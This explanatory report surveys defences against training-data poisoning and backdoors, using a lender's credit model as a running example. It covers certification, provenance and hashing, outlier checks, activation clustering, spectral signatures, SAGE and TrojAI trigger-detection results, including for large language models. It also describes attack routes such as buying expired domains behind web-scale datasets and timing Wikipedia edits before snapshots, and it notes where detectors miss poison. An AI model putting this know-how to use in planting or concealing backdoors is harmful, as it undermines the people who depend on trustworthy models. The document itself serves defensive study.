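The experiments used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a two-class version of each, with 10,000 models trained for each MNIST ensemble and 1,000 for each CIFAR-10 ensemble. One task was to tell the digit 1 from the digit 7 under a backdoor attack that could make only small changes. With 2% of the training images poisoned, the method guaranteed correct answers for more than 45% of test images. An earlier method that added noise without sampling could not guarantee any correct answers once more than 0.5% of the training images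 were poisoned.

The advantage of adding noise shrinks quickly as the attacker is allowed to change each example more. On MNIST, it had almost disappeared when the permitted change to each image was doubled. If a dishonest broker invented borrowers instead of slightly altering real ones, the lender would have to rely on random sampling alone. Noise in the labels helped only in the two-class tasks, which is somewhat encouraging for a lender that predicts only repayment or default. The mathematics allows for data that mixes numbers and categories, but Rose and Oprea haven't tested the method on tables.

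### Exact answers for very small models

All the voting methods change how the firm trains and uses its model. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (February 2026), Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues instead calculate the worst an attacker could do to an ordinary training procedure. They write the attacker's choices, every step of training and the final test as one optimisation problem. A yes/no variable for each record shows whether the attacker has altered it, and a general-purpose solver searches for the most damaging combination of changes.

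As it runs, the solver tracks the worst attack it has found and an upper limit on the damage any attack could do. When that attack's damage equals the limit, the answer is exact. If time runs out first, the limit is still a valid guarantee, though it may be much too pessimistic.

So far, the method works only on a very small scale. The tests used single-layer linear models and three datasets of 80, 100 and 320 training records. With 100 records and an hour per problem, the solver could find the exact answer only when the attacker changed fewer than six labels. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels from 100, and about 8 × 10^22 ways to choose five from 100,000. The result also applies to only one random starting point and one order of the training data.

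The main use of exact calculation for now is to check faster methods. On these small datasets, existing approximate methods guaranteed only 0% accuracy even where the exact calculation guaranteed much more. A firm that gets a 0% guarantee from an approximate method therefore can't tell whether its model is fragile or the calculation is too cautious.

### How much error is unavoidable

No training method can fully make up for malicious data. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied a learner that usually receives honest examples but sometimes gets one chosen by an adversary with unlimited computing power. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* states the limit for this setting. No method can guarantee an error as low as e if the malicious share of the data is e/(1 + e) or more, however much data it has. Equivalently, if a share m of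 the records is malicious, the lowest error that any method could guarantee is

m / (1 − m)

With 5% malicious records, this is 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%.

Suppose the lender has 95,000 honest records and 5,000 malicious ones, and that 5,000 of the honest borrowers are couriers. To keep the example simple, assume that couriers either all repay or all default. If they all repay, the attacker adds 5,000 invented couriers who defaulted. If they all default, the attacker adds 5,000 who repaid. The lender sees the same table either way, with 10,000 couriers, half of whom repaid. If its model approves couriers, it will be wrong about every one of them in the case where they default, and if it refuses them, it will be wrong in the case where they repay. Since couriers make up 5.3% of honest borrowers, that is the error rate. (Deciding couriers' applications by coin toss would halve it in both cases,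 but no lender would want to do that.)

A larger table doesn't help if the malicious share stays the same. Random mistakes are much less harmful. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that many efficient methods can reach any desired accuracy when each label has the same independent chance of being wrong, if that chance is below one half. Random mistakes would affect couriers no more than anyone else, so most of the couriers' labels would still be right.

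The limit applies to the worst case, and real data may be easier to defend. TRIM did well with 20% of the records poisoned because the researchers tested it against particular attacks on particular datasets, where honest records followed a pattern that the poison couldn't hide. But the courier example shows why small groups are so hard to protect. A broker with 2,000 rows could create the same confusion about any group with up to 2,000 honest records in the table. For the self-employed drivers, about 500 invented loans would be enough.

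### When most of the data is untrusted

If at least half of the records are false, the attacker can make the false data as convincing as the real data, so no method can always find the right model. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) showed that an algorithm can still produce a short list of models, at least one of which is close to what the real data would have given.

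For example, a lender might buy 100,000 loan histories from an online marketplace and believe only 20% are genuine. The sellers could have invented four other sets of 20,000 loans, each with its own consistent relationship between income and default. The lender can't tell from the table which of the five sets is real, but it can fit a model to each and keep all five models.

The list can be short because false records that closely resemble the genuine ones can't move the model far, and the algorithm can separate out those that differ a lot. A false set also has to be about as large as the genuine one to be equally plausible, and a table can hold only five separate sets that each make up 20% of its records.

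The lender can then choose from the list using a trusted set, a small collection of records it has verified independently. This takes far fewer records than training a model, and the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Suppose the right model misclassifies 10% of loans and each of the others misclassifies 30%. A standard probability bound shows that about 220 verified loans are enough to pick the right model from five candidates with 95% confidence, and about 460 are enough for 500 candidates.

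The theory assumes that the genuine records are independent draws from the population the lender cares about, and that their gradients don't vary too much in any direction. It also requires a convex loss, so it covers logistic regression but not neural networks. The trusted set must come from the same population. If the lender has verified only its safest customers, it could choose a model that is wrong about everyone else. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) relaxes some of these assumptions for a much simpler model, a single threshold such as a maximum debt ratio. For that model, a small verified set makes learning possible even when most of the people supplying labels are malicious.

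The models on the list may not be very accurate. When Charikar and colleagues estimate an average, the bound on the error roughly doubles if the genuine share falls from 20% to 5%. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that earlier methods produced only low-accuracy lists. A trusted set can be used to choose from such a list, but it can't correct the candidates' errors. Diakonikolas and colleagues write that the 2016 algorithm must solve a very large optimisation problem and performs noticeably worse than ordinary training when the data is clean. A lender with tens of thousands of verified loans on its own books would probably do better to train on those alone. The list is more useful to a firm entering a new market that has perhaps a few hundred loans whose outcomes it can verify and a large table from strangers.

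## What can records of where data came from establish?

Provenance records show which supplier sent each row of data. A lender needs this information to drop a bad supplier's loans or give each supplier a single vote. Good records also let the lender check that a file is the one its supplier sent, find out who changed a label, and rebuild a model without a source that turned out to be dishonest, but they can't show that the borrowers in the file exist.

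### A provenance audit for the lender

The steps below largely follow *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with other US and allied agencies.

1. List every source of records and everyone who can write to it. For the lender, the sources are its own payment ledger, each broker, each smaller lender in the pool and any data it buys. The people who can write to the table include employees and contractors, and some automated programs can too.
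2. Compute a cryptographic hash of each delivery as it arrives, and check the supplier's signature.
3. Log every later change, with the time, the person and the reason. For each "repaid" or "defaulted" label, record who set it and on what evidence.
4. Keep every version of the table, and record which version, code and settings produced each model.
5. Apply the same checks to any model that comes from outside.

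A cryptographic hash is a short code that a fixed formula computes from a file. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits however long the file is. Changing one digit of one borrower's income gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code. If the partner computed the hash h before sending its file, the lender accepts the file only if

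SHA-256(file received) = h

The lender also has to be sure that the hash h is genuine. If the file and the hash arrive in the same email, an intruder who replaces one can replace the other. A digital signature solves this. The partner computes it from the file with a private key that nobody else holds, and the lender checks it with the matching public key, which it can obtain when the two firms sign their contract.

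*Trainwreck* (2023), a study of an attack on image training data, adds that the defender needs a copy of the data guaranteed to be clean, and should avoid older hashes such as MD5. A dishonest supplier could make two different files with the same MD5 hash, show one to an auditor and deliver the other.

The NSA recommends keeping the log as an append-only ledger, which lets people add entries but not alter old ones. One way to build it is to include in each entry the hash of the previous one. If someone then edits an old entry, the hashes of all later entries stop matching. Someone outside the team that runs the log should keep a copy of the latest hash, because an administrator with full control could recompute the whole chain. The NSA also wants each person who revises the data to sign the revision. If the database fails its check at the start of a training run, the firm should stop the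 run and look for changes.

Saved versions are most useful after something has gone wrong. Suppose the lender learns in October that a broker has been inventing loans since January. Its records show which quarterly models used the broker's files, so it can remove those rows and retrain. It must also recompute anything it derived from them, such as the average default rate in each town, or the invented loans will still affect those figures. If it hasn't saved the old code and settings, it may not be able to tell which changes in the new model came from removing the broker's data.

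A lender that buys a model to read payslips can compare the model file with the developer's published hash and keep a register of the versions it has tested and approved, but it can't hash training data it has never seen. The NSA also suggests asking the developer to certify that the training data contained no known compromised data. A developer could honestly certify this and still have trained on poisoned data without noticing.

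### Datasets made of links

Some of the largest public datasets show what can happen without hashes. For reasons of cost, privacy and copyright, their maintainers publish a list of web links with captions, and users download the pictures themselves. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that a picture can change after the maintainer lists it and before a user downloads it. Anyone who buys an expired web address controls what it serves. At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of captioned pictures, for $60 a year. For LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 pictures.

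New datasets were vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile. On the day of its release, 0.1% of its pictures were already on expired web addresses that an attacker could have bought for less than $1,000.

These small shares are enough to do damage. Carlini and colleagues simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 pictures (0.00025% of the total) without changing the captions. The resulting model misclassified the chosen picture 60% of the time. They also searched two datasets for signs of a real attack of this kind and found none.

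A hash of each picture stops this attack, because the downloader can discard any picture that no longer matches. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six datasets added SHA-256 hashes, and the most popular download tool gained an option to check them. The check also discards many harmless pictures. Of the 3.3 million pictures in a 2018 dataset called CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites often resize or re-encode their pictures, which changes the hash. The lender would have the same problem if it hashed a partner's file after a spreadsheet program had reformatted the dates, so it should hash the file exactly as it arrives. Some looser hashes tolerate small changes to a picture, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture to match one.

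Hashes don't help if the data is already poisoned when the maintainer makes the official copy. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its articles on a known schedule, so a vandal can edit a page just beforehand. Moderators may undo the edit within minutes, but it stays in the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues estimated that such edits could have got into 6.5% of English articles, though they expected bans and limits on editing to keep the real figure much lower. They suggested that Wikipedia apply moderators' later corrections to each snapshot before releasing it. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%. A lender could likewise hold new deliveries for a few weeks before training on them, to give partners time to report errors or break-ins.

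LAION (2024), the non-profit behind several of these datasets, describes a case in which hashes matched but the content was unacceptable. It hashed the pictures in its largest dataset, LAION-5B, in early 2023 in response to the work of Carlini and colleagues. That December, a Stanford researcher reported that the dataset contained 1,008 links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. The images had been in the dataset when LAION hashed it, so a hash check would have accepted them as genuine. LAION withdrew the dataset, compared its hashes with child-protection organisations' lists of known illegal images, and removed 2,236 links before publishing a new version in August 2024. The hashes helped only once somebody else had identified and listed the illegal images, so they would not help a lender detect a borrower whom a broker had just invented.

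### Genuine signatures on false records

A matching hash proves that the data is the same as when somebody computed the hash, and a valid signature proves that somebody with the supplier's private key signed it. Neither is evidence about what happened to the data earlier. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, issued by New Zealand's cybersecurity centre (NCSC-NZ) jointly with agencies from seven other countries, also warns that these checks don't cover changes made before the source published the data.

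A dishonest partner can therefore pass every check. In December 2025, the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges over the collapse of Tricolor, a company that sold used cars and lent buyers the money for them. Prosecutors allege that its executives gave falsified loan data to the banks that financed it, and two of the executives have pleaded guilty. According to the indictment, quoted by ABC News (2025), the company made delinquent loans appear current and pledged the same loans to several banks. Bloomberg Government's *Tricolor Founder Chu Charged With Alleged Fraud, DOJ Says* reports that the company had pledged about $2.2 billion in assets, while its internal records showed only about $1.4 billion. The alleged aim was to borrow money, not to poison a model. But a lender that trained a model on such files would have used false labels, even though Tricolor's signature on the files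 would have been valid.

An honest partner may also be hacked. If an intruder alters its loan histories before the partner signs the file, the lender's check still passes, because the check detects only changes made after signing. An intruder who steals the private key can sign anything until the partner notices and cancels the key. Once the partner knows when the break-in began, the lender can use good records to find every delivery since that date and compare it with the partner's clean backups, if there are any.

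An employee with write access is easier to catch if they act after the lender has hashed the table. The next hash check would reveal 500 changed labels, provided the employee couldn't also edit the stored hashes. But an employee whose job is to correct labels could enter 500 false corrections, and the log would show them as properly signed. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, recommend storage that nobody can overwrite, regular re-hashing, and approval by more than one person for any change to a dataset. The lender's second approver would have to compare the new labels with the payment ledger, because a false correction can look ordinary on its own.

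Customers can supply false labels too. Suppose a borrower stops paying and falsely claims that someone else took out the loan in their name. If the lender believes this and removes the loan from its list of defaults, the claim has changed the training data. The NSA wants firms to protect user feedback as carefully as other training data, but protecting feedback doesn't establish whether it is true. The lender can at least mark the label as unverified in its log and keep the loan out of training until somebody has investigated.

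To find out whether loans are real, the lender needs evidence that the supplier doesn't control, such as bank payments. Suppose 500 of a broker's 2,000 loans are invented, and the check never misses a fake. If the lender checks 11 loans at random, it has about a 96% chance of finding at least one fake. If only 20 are invented, it has to check about 280 for a 95% chance. Provenance records make this practical by showing which loans came from the broker. If the lender spread the same 280 checks over the whole table of 100,000 loans, it would probably find none of the 20.

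### The official guidance of 2025 and 2026

The NSA's document came out on 22 May 2025. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), a notice from the US cybersecurity agency that co-wrote it, encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it. The guidance lists ten practices, three of which cover provenance tracking, hashes and signatures. The other seven are trusted computing systems, access controls, encryption, secure storage, privacy techniques, secure deletion and regular risk assessments. The guidance also advises firms to check for anomalies before every training run and to require certification from data and model suppliers.

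These measures make it much harder to alter data secretly once the lender has it. They offer less protection against a supplier who lies, since the certificate comes from the supplier. The agencies acknowledge that filtering malicious data from the largest training sets is a best-effort task for which they can't yet prescribe precise methods, and they warn that human reviewers may miss subtle edits.

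The guidance tells firms that abrupt changes in a model's performance are more likely to mean an attack, while gradual ones are more likely to mean drift, the natural change in incoming data over time. This advice could help a patient attacker. If a broker moved the line between approval and refusal a little at each retraining, as in the slow attack that Zeng and colleagues describe, the change would look like drift.

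The eight-country guidance is newer, but it refers readers to the 2025 document on data security and doesn't replace it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), a summary of the March 2026 changes, lists new sections on quarantining and testing outside data and on testing model performance. Under the new advice, the lender would keep each partner's file on an isolated system and scan it for malicious content before moving it to the training table. The guidance also warns that a performance test is worthless if the reference data is poisoned too, as it could be when test loans and training loans come from the same partners.

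### How complete are the records in practice?

The clearest evidence comes from the 13 link-based datasets that Carlini and colleagues list. Eight now have cryptographic hashes of the pictures, including six that added them after the warning. Three of the five without hashes came out after the paper first appeared. Even when hashes exist, users may not check them. Two older collections of face pictures already had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each collection, only one checked them.

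Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note, recommends that AI companies keep tamper-proof records of all their training data. Its author suspects that the leading companies currently audit only the finished model.

No survey seems to have measured how complete firms' records are for tables like the lender's. Banerjee and Aarne note that many of the safeguards they recommend slow people down, which discourages companies from adopting them. They add that researchers still need to work out how a data supplier could credibly prove to a buyer that its data is sound.

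## What can inspecting the data itself reveal?

A broker's file can have a valid signature and still describe borrowers who don't exist, so the lender also has to examine the records themselves. Most inspection methods score each record by how odd it looks, and the lender then removes or investigates those with the highest scores. A record may look odd because of its features, its label, the way a trained network processes it, or its effect on a particular decision.

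### Unusual features

The simplest outlier test measures how many standard deviations each figure lies from its column's average and flags anything beyond a limit such as four. This catches typing errors and careless fabrications, such as a shop assistant's income recorded as $9 million.

A better test also considers how the columns vary together. Suppose income and loan amount have a correlation of 0.9, and a record shows a loan 1.5 standard deviations above average and an income 1.5 below. Neither figure is unusual by itself. But with that correlation, the gap between the two standardised figures has a standard deviation of only 0.45, so this record's gap of 3 is 6.7 standard deviations from the average gap.

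Both tests depend on poisoned records looking different from genuine ones and on the lender knowing what genuine ones look like. If the lender computes its averages from the untrusted table, the poisoned records affect those averages. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, note that an earlier outlier defence became much less effective without a trusted dataset to learn from. Outlier tests also miss an invented borrower whose figures resemble a real customer's.

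### Unlikely labels

Label checks look for records with ordinary features but a surprising label. One kind compares each record with the most similar records in the table and flags it if most of them have a different label. Another kind flags a record if a model that was not trained on it gives its stated label a low probability. The record is left out of training because a flexible model can memorise a false label. To get these held-out predictions, the lender splits the table into five parts, trains a model on four, predicts the labels in the fifth, and repeats this until every record has a prediction.

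These checks can catch an intruder who swaps labels, provided that similar records normally have the same label. That is true of photographs of trucks, but much less so of loans. Among 10,000 similar borrowers who each have a 5% chance of default, about 500 will default. If an intruder changes another 100 labels from "repaid" to "defaulted", the checks will flag all 600 or so defaults, of which only about one in six is false.

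Invented records can also make each other look genuine. Suppose the lender's table has 500 real self-employed drivers, 100 of whom defaulted, and a broker adds 500 invented drivers who all repaid. An invented driver's nearest neighbours mostly repaid too, so its record passes the check. The check instead flags the 100 real drivers who defaulted, whose records the model needs to predict drivers' defaults correctly.

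Neighbour checks do better against some attacks on images, in which the attacker keeps the correct label but alters a picture slightly so that a network processes it like a picture of something else. The altered picture then sits among neighbours with a different label. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) tested a check called Deep k-NN on three such attacks, with 500 poisoned pictures among CIFAR-10's 50,000. On average, the check found between 19 and 219 of them, depending on the attack, and between 46% and 91% of the pictures it removed were unpoisoned. Although it missed most of the poisoned pictures, the attacks then succeeded in at most 20% of trials, compared with up to 100% without a defence.

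### Patterns inside a trained network

Backdoor records can look ordinary in the table but still stand out inside a model trained on them. A neural network converts each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, which its last layer uses to make the decision. If a network has learned to label stop signs with a sticker as speed limits, their representations differ from those of real speed limit signs, because the network bases the same label on different features.

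Activation clustering, the method of Chen and colleagues, uses this difference:

1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
2. Run each training record through the network and save its representation.
3. Take one class at a time and compress the representations to about ten numbers each.
4. Split the class into two clusters of similar records.
5. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

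The last step is necessary because the procedure always produces two clusters, even from clean data. One test compares their sizes. In the experiments, clean classes split between 50/50 and 70/30, while classes with 15% poison nearly always split 85/15. A second test, the silhouette score, measures how clearly the clusters separate. A third removes a cluster, retrains the network without it, and has the new network classify the removed records. The network mostly gives clean records their stated label, but it gives poisoned records the label of the class they came from.

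The third test takes the most computation and worked best. In a class of warning signs with 30% poison, the clusters split 71/29, which would not be unusual for a clean class, and the silhouette score was 0.09 with or without poison. Retraining without the smaller cluster revealed the poison, because the new network assigned 99% of the removed pictures to their original class.

Chen and colleagues poisoned 10% of each class of handwritten digits, then separated the poisoned images from the clean ones with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels was only 58.6% accurate. They also found all the poisoned reviews in a set of film reviews, where the trigger was a made-up signature at the end. The most common words in the smaller cluster included the signature, along with "good" and "fun", even though every review in it was labelled negative. A lender could do the same by listing the most common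 loan amounts, purposes and suppliers in a suspicious cluster.

Spectral signatures, another method from 2018, gives each record a score instead of dividing the class in two. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, compute it as

score(record) = [(representation − class average) · v]²

where v, the top singular vector, is the direction in which the representations of that class vary most. The dot product measures how far the record lies from the average along v. As with SEVER, which scores gradients in the same way, the developer then removes the records with the highest scores and retrains.

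This works if the poison itself causes most of the variation. Suppose a share ε of a class is poisoned, and the average poisoned representation lies a distance Δ from the average honest one. (This ε is a share of records, not the limit on changes used in adversarial training.) The poison then adds variance of

ε × (1 − ε) × Δ²

along the line between the two averages. If honest representations have a variance of 1 in each direction, 5% poison at a distance of 11 adds about 5.7, so v points almost straight at the poison. At the same distance, 0.1% poison adds only 0.12. The direction v then mostly reflects honest variation, such as the difference between salaried and seasonal workers, and the highest scores go to honest people at the extremes.

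Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the two groups if Δ² is at least 6/ε in these units. A distance of about 11 is therefore enough for 5% poison, about 24 for 1% and about 77 for 0.1%. The method may also succeed at shorter distances, which the proof does not cover.

In their main tests on CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned pictures to a class of 5,000. One round of removal left ten or fewer poisoned pictures in all but two cases, and 57 in the worst. After retraining, the trigger worked about as rarely as it did on a network trained on clean data. But the auditor doesn't know which class contains the poison, so the method removes 1.5 times the suspected number of poisoned pictures from every class. If the auditor suspects 250, the method removes 375 pictures from each of the ten classes, and at least 3,500 of the pictures removed are clean.

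The closest evidence to the lender's case comes from *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (2023), which applied spectral signatures to a TabNet model on several tables, including one of loans. It found a clear separation between poisoned and clean records. Boosted trees have no representations to inspect, so a lender that uses them could train a small network on the same table just for the audit, though this would reveal only poison that the network also learns.

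Both methods depend on poisoned examples having a distinct representation, but some backdoors don't produce one. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), activation clustering works poorly when the trigger is a single pixel in a CIFAR-10 picture. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on 100 poisoned pictures in a class of 800, all 100 with correct labels and no visible trigger. The auditor knew which class to check and flagged 135 pictures, but in most tests none of them was poisoned.

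Backdoors that use correctly labelled examples also caused trouble in newer tests. Han and colleagues tried activation clustering on four of them. It cut the success rate of one from 91% to 4%, but the other three still worked around 90% of the time, about as often as with no defence. Handling several backdoors at once is also difficult. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) found that spectral signatures did best on CIFAR-10 among the existing defences it compared, but failed on German traffic signs.

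### Tracing a bad decision to its records

Suppose a self-employed driver defaults on a loan that the lender's model had rated as very safe. The lender can ask which training records caused the rating. The direct answer would be to remove one record, retrain, see how the rating changes, and repeat this for every record in the table. Influence functions estimate the change without retraining:

change in loss on this case ≈ (1/n) × g(case) · H⁻¹ g(record)

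Here g is the gradient, as in SEVER, and H describes how sharply the average loss curves around the trained settings. A negative result means the model would have done better on this case without the record.

Suppose for simplicity that the model predicts the default rate among all drivers in its table. With the same 500 honest and 500 invented drivers as before, it predicts 10%. Removing one invented record raises this by only 0.01 percentage points. Removing an honest driver who repaid has the same effect, so an auditor can't use influence alone to tell a real borrower from an invented one.

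Grouping the records by supplier is more informative. If the lender removes all the broker's drivers, the prediction goes back to 20%. Adding up the 500 individual estimates would suggest a rise of only 5 points, half the true figure, because each estimate assumes that the other 499 records stay in the data. The lender should retrain without the suspicious supplier instead of relying on the sum. A large change still isn't proof of fraud, since an honest broker with unusually reliable clients would cause one too.

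Influence analysis suits targeted poisoning that has already caused a visible mistake. Tran and colleagues point out that it doesn't directly apply to backdoors, since the lender would have no bad decision to trace until someone had used the trigger. *Data Poisoning Detection*, the Alan Turing Institute's guide to these methods, also warns that a thorough analysis may take hours or days on a dataset with millions of records.

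### Testing new data against a trusted set

With a trusted set, the lender can check how new records affect the model's performance on cases it knows to be genuine. Nelson and colleagues proposed an early version of this method, RONI ("reject on negative impact"), for spam filters in 2009. RONI trains one model with a new message or batch and another without it, compares their errors on verified messages, and rejects the new data if it noticeably increases errors.

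RONI is suited to detecting poison that makes a model worse in general. If a partner's file with swapped labels raises errors on 1,000 verified loans from 100 to 150, the lender has good reason to reject the file. RONI gives little protection against poison that targets a small group. Drivers make up 0.5% of applicants, so an ordinary sample of 1,000 verified loans contains about five drivers, and perhaps one who defaulted. A poisoned model that approves every driver might make only one extra mistake. The lender could add several hundred verified drivers to the trusted set, but only if it suspected that somebody was targeting them.

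Chen and colleagues give two reasons why RONI doesn't work against backdoors in neural networks. The number of retrainings grows with the size of the dataset, which takes too much computation for large networks, and the verified cases don't contain the trigger. A lender with a logistic regression and a dozen suppliers could keep the computation manageable by testing whole deliveries instead of single records.

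### SAGE

Other defences use a trusted set as a sample of clean data. According to Han and colleagues, these defences typically need between 100 and 10,000 verified images, and their performance collapses if even 1% of those images are poisoned. In *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, Gupta and Passerone (2026) train their detectors on 10% to 50% of the data. SAGE, which Han and colleagues published in October 2026, needs only a few verified records, but some must be confirmed poison.

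The method compares each new picture with the verified ones. First, the developer trains a network on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100, so that pictures of the same class get similar representations. This network then measures the similarity between every unverified picture and each verified one. A picture's score is the share of the total weight that belongs to the verified poison:

score = (sum of weights for verified poisoned pictures) / (sum of weights for all verified pictures)

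where each weight is e^(τ × similarity), and τ (tau), which the network learns in training, controls how strongly the closest matches dominate. The developer removes any picture that scores 0.5 or more.

For CIFAR-10, the verified set had 20 clean pictures, two from each of the ten classes, and two poisoned ones. Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.8 to both poisoned examples and 0.5 to all the clean ones. With τ = 13, close to the value training produced in several of the paper's tuning runs, the score is 0.83 and the developer removes the picture. If the similarity to the poisoned examples were 0.6, the score would be 0.27 and the developer would keep it.

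| Test | Poisoned pictures | Attack success, no defence | Attack success with SAGE | Poison found | Honest pictures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, three attacks aimed at single pictures | 500 of 50,000 (1%) | 15–100% | 0–5% | 480–500 | 272–505 |
| Tiny ImageNet, one of these attacks | 250 of 100,000 (0.25%) | 30% | 10% | 126 | 61 |
| CIFAR-10, four backdoors | 1% of the training set | 90–94% | 13–46% | Not reported | Not reported |

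Against attacks aimed at single pictures, SAGE matched or beat every rival on CIFAR-10. Its backdoor results are weaker than a comparison with the other defences may suggest. An attacker whose trigger works 46% of the time would still get a loan after two or three applications. One rival, FLARE, lowered the success rate of all four backdoors to about 10% or less, but removed so much data that the model's accuracy on clean data fell to between 46% and 55%.

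Whether the verified set covered every class mattered more than how large it was. In a separate comparison, the method wrongly removed about 200 pictures when it had two verified examples from each class, and between 1,500 and 2,200 when the verified examples were chosen at random. A lender using a similar method would presumably need verified examples of each main type of borrower, including rare ones.

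The lender would also have to find the first poisoned records. If 1% of the table is poisoned, an inspector who never missed a poisoned record would have to check about 200 records on average to find two. But Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisoned pictures that had correct labels. At that rate, an inspector would have to check more than 1,400 records on average to find two. The lender could do better by checking loans against bank payments, or by starting from a fraud it has already discovered.

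All the tests used images, and Han and colleagues say that other kinds of data would need separate evaluation. A version for loan data would need a network trained on other loan records that the attacker couldn't have tampered with. The experiments also assume that nobody building the verified set mistakes a poisoned example for a clean one.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a lender buys into a pool of one million loan records, 250 of which are poisoned. The lender's detector catches 95% of the poisoned records and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones.

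| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 238 | 12 | 250 |
| Honest | 9,997 | 989,753 | 999,750 |
| Total | 10,235 | 989,765 | 1,000,000 |

Only 2.3% of the alarms are correct. Honest records outnumber poisoned ones by about 4,000 to one, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces far more false alarms than correct ones. At ten minutes per alarm, reviewing the whole list takes about 1,700 hours, most of a working year. Since nearly all the flagged records are honest, a tired reviewer could easily start approving them without checking properly. Twelve poisoned records also remain in the table, which may or may not be enough for the attack to work.

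Even if the detector caught all 250, only 2.4% of its alarms would be correct, so raising the detection rate barely helps. Reducing false alarms helps far more. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, 19% of the alarms would be correct, and with a rate of 0.01%, 70% would be. Running a second detector with the same error rates on the 10,235 flagged records would also bring the figure to about 70%, but only if the two detectors made their mistakes independently. They may not, because an honest borrower with unusual finances would probably set off both.

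The same arithmetic applies to published results. In one of its CIFAR-10 tests, SAGE found all 500 poisoned pictures but also wrongly removed 347 clean ones, about 0.7% of the clean pictures, so about 59% of its alarms were correct. With the same error rates and 250 poisoned records in a million, only about 3.4% of alarms would be correct. A firm should therefore ask a vendor for the false-alarm rate on clean data, not just the share of alarms that were correct in a test with plenty of poison.

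Deleting every flagged record would avoid the review and remove only 1% of the lender's table, but the Alan Turing Institute warns that false alarms tend to remove legitimate but unusual examples. If the pool contained 20,000 seasonal workers and the detector wrongly flagged a fifth of them, deletion would remove 4,000 legitimate records, and the next model would have a fifth less evidence about people like them. If the flagged workers were mainly those who had repaid despite irregular incomes, the model would overestimate the risk of irregular incomes, and the lender would refuse honest applicants as a result.

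Provenance records can make the alarms much more useful. Suppose all 250 poisoned records came from one broker that supplied 2,000. The detector would flag about 255 of that broker's records, or 13%, compared with 1% of records from other suppliers. The lender could then check a few dozen of the broker's loans against bank payments instead of reviewing all 10,235 flagged records. An honest broker that specialises in seasonal workers could also have a high rate, so the lender should make this check before dropping a supplier.

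### Searching a trained model for a trigger

A firm that buys a model usually can't see the training data, but it can look for a backdoor in the model itself. One approach is trigger inversion, which tries to reconstruct the trigger. *Neural Cleanse*, an influential early version for images, works as follows:

1. For each class, search for the smallest change that makes the model assign nearly every input to that class.
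2. Compare the sizes of these changes across the classes.
3. If one class needs a much smaller change than the rest, treat that change as a possible trigger.

The comparison uses the median size of the change each class needs and the median distance from that size. If the median size is 100, the median distance is 10, and one class needs a change of only 30, that class scores (100 − 30)/(1.48 × 10), or about 4.7. A score above 2 counts as suspicious.

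This rule can't work for a model with only two outcomes. If one outcome needs a change of 100 and the other 30, the median is 65 and both lie 35 away, so each scores 35/(1.48 × 35), or about 0.67. Any two unequal sizes give the same score. *CatBack* reports that Neural Cleanse missed its backdoors in tabular models, with most scores around 0.67, as this arithmetic predicts for a two-class task. A lender that predicts repayment or default would have to compare its model with models it knows to be clean.

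The largest set of tests comes from TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA that began in 2020. Its organisers repeatedly asked research teams to tell backdoored models from clean ones in a mixed set. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) lists results for trigger inversion in 17 rounds. AUC here measures how well the suspicion scores rank backdoored models above clean ones.

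| What the models did | Rounds | Best AUC in each round |
|---|---|---|
| Classify images | 5 | 0.86–0.93 |
| Find objects in images | 2 | 0.93–0.96 |
| Analyse text | 5 | 0.92–0.95 |
| Play a simple game | 2 | 1.00 |
| Screen Android apps | 1 | 0.99 |
| Detect hackers' network traffic | 1 | 0.71 |
| Generate text (large language models) | 1 | 1.00 |

These scores are high, but the teams had tuned their detectors to each round. Reese and colleagues found that detectors that worked well for one type of AI often failed for another, and that many were very sensitive to how the developer had trained the model. The perfect result on language models was also for backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. On a set of only 12 models with less reliable triggers, the four best detectors' scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. But in a round on answering questions, weaker backdoors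 lowered the typical AUC by less than 0.05.

A search for triggers may raise a false alarm by reporting a shortcut that a clean model learned from honest data, such as associating cows with grass. A credit model might learn that people who borrow for one rare purpose nearly always repay. Such a shortcut isn't evidence that anybody tampered with the model, but the lender should still fix the weakness, since applicants could exploit it.

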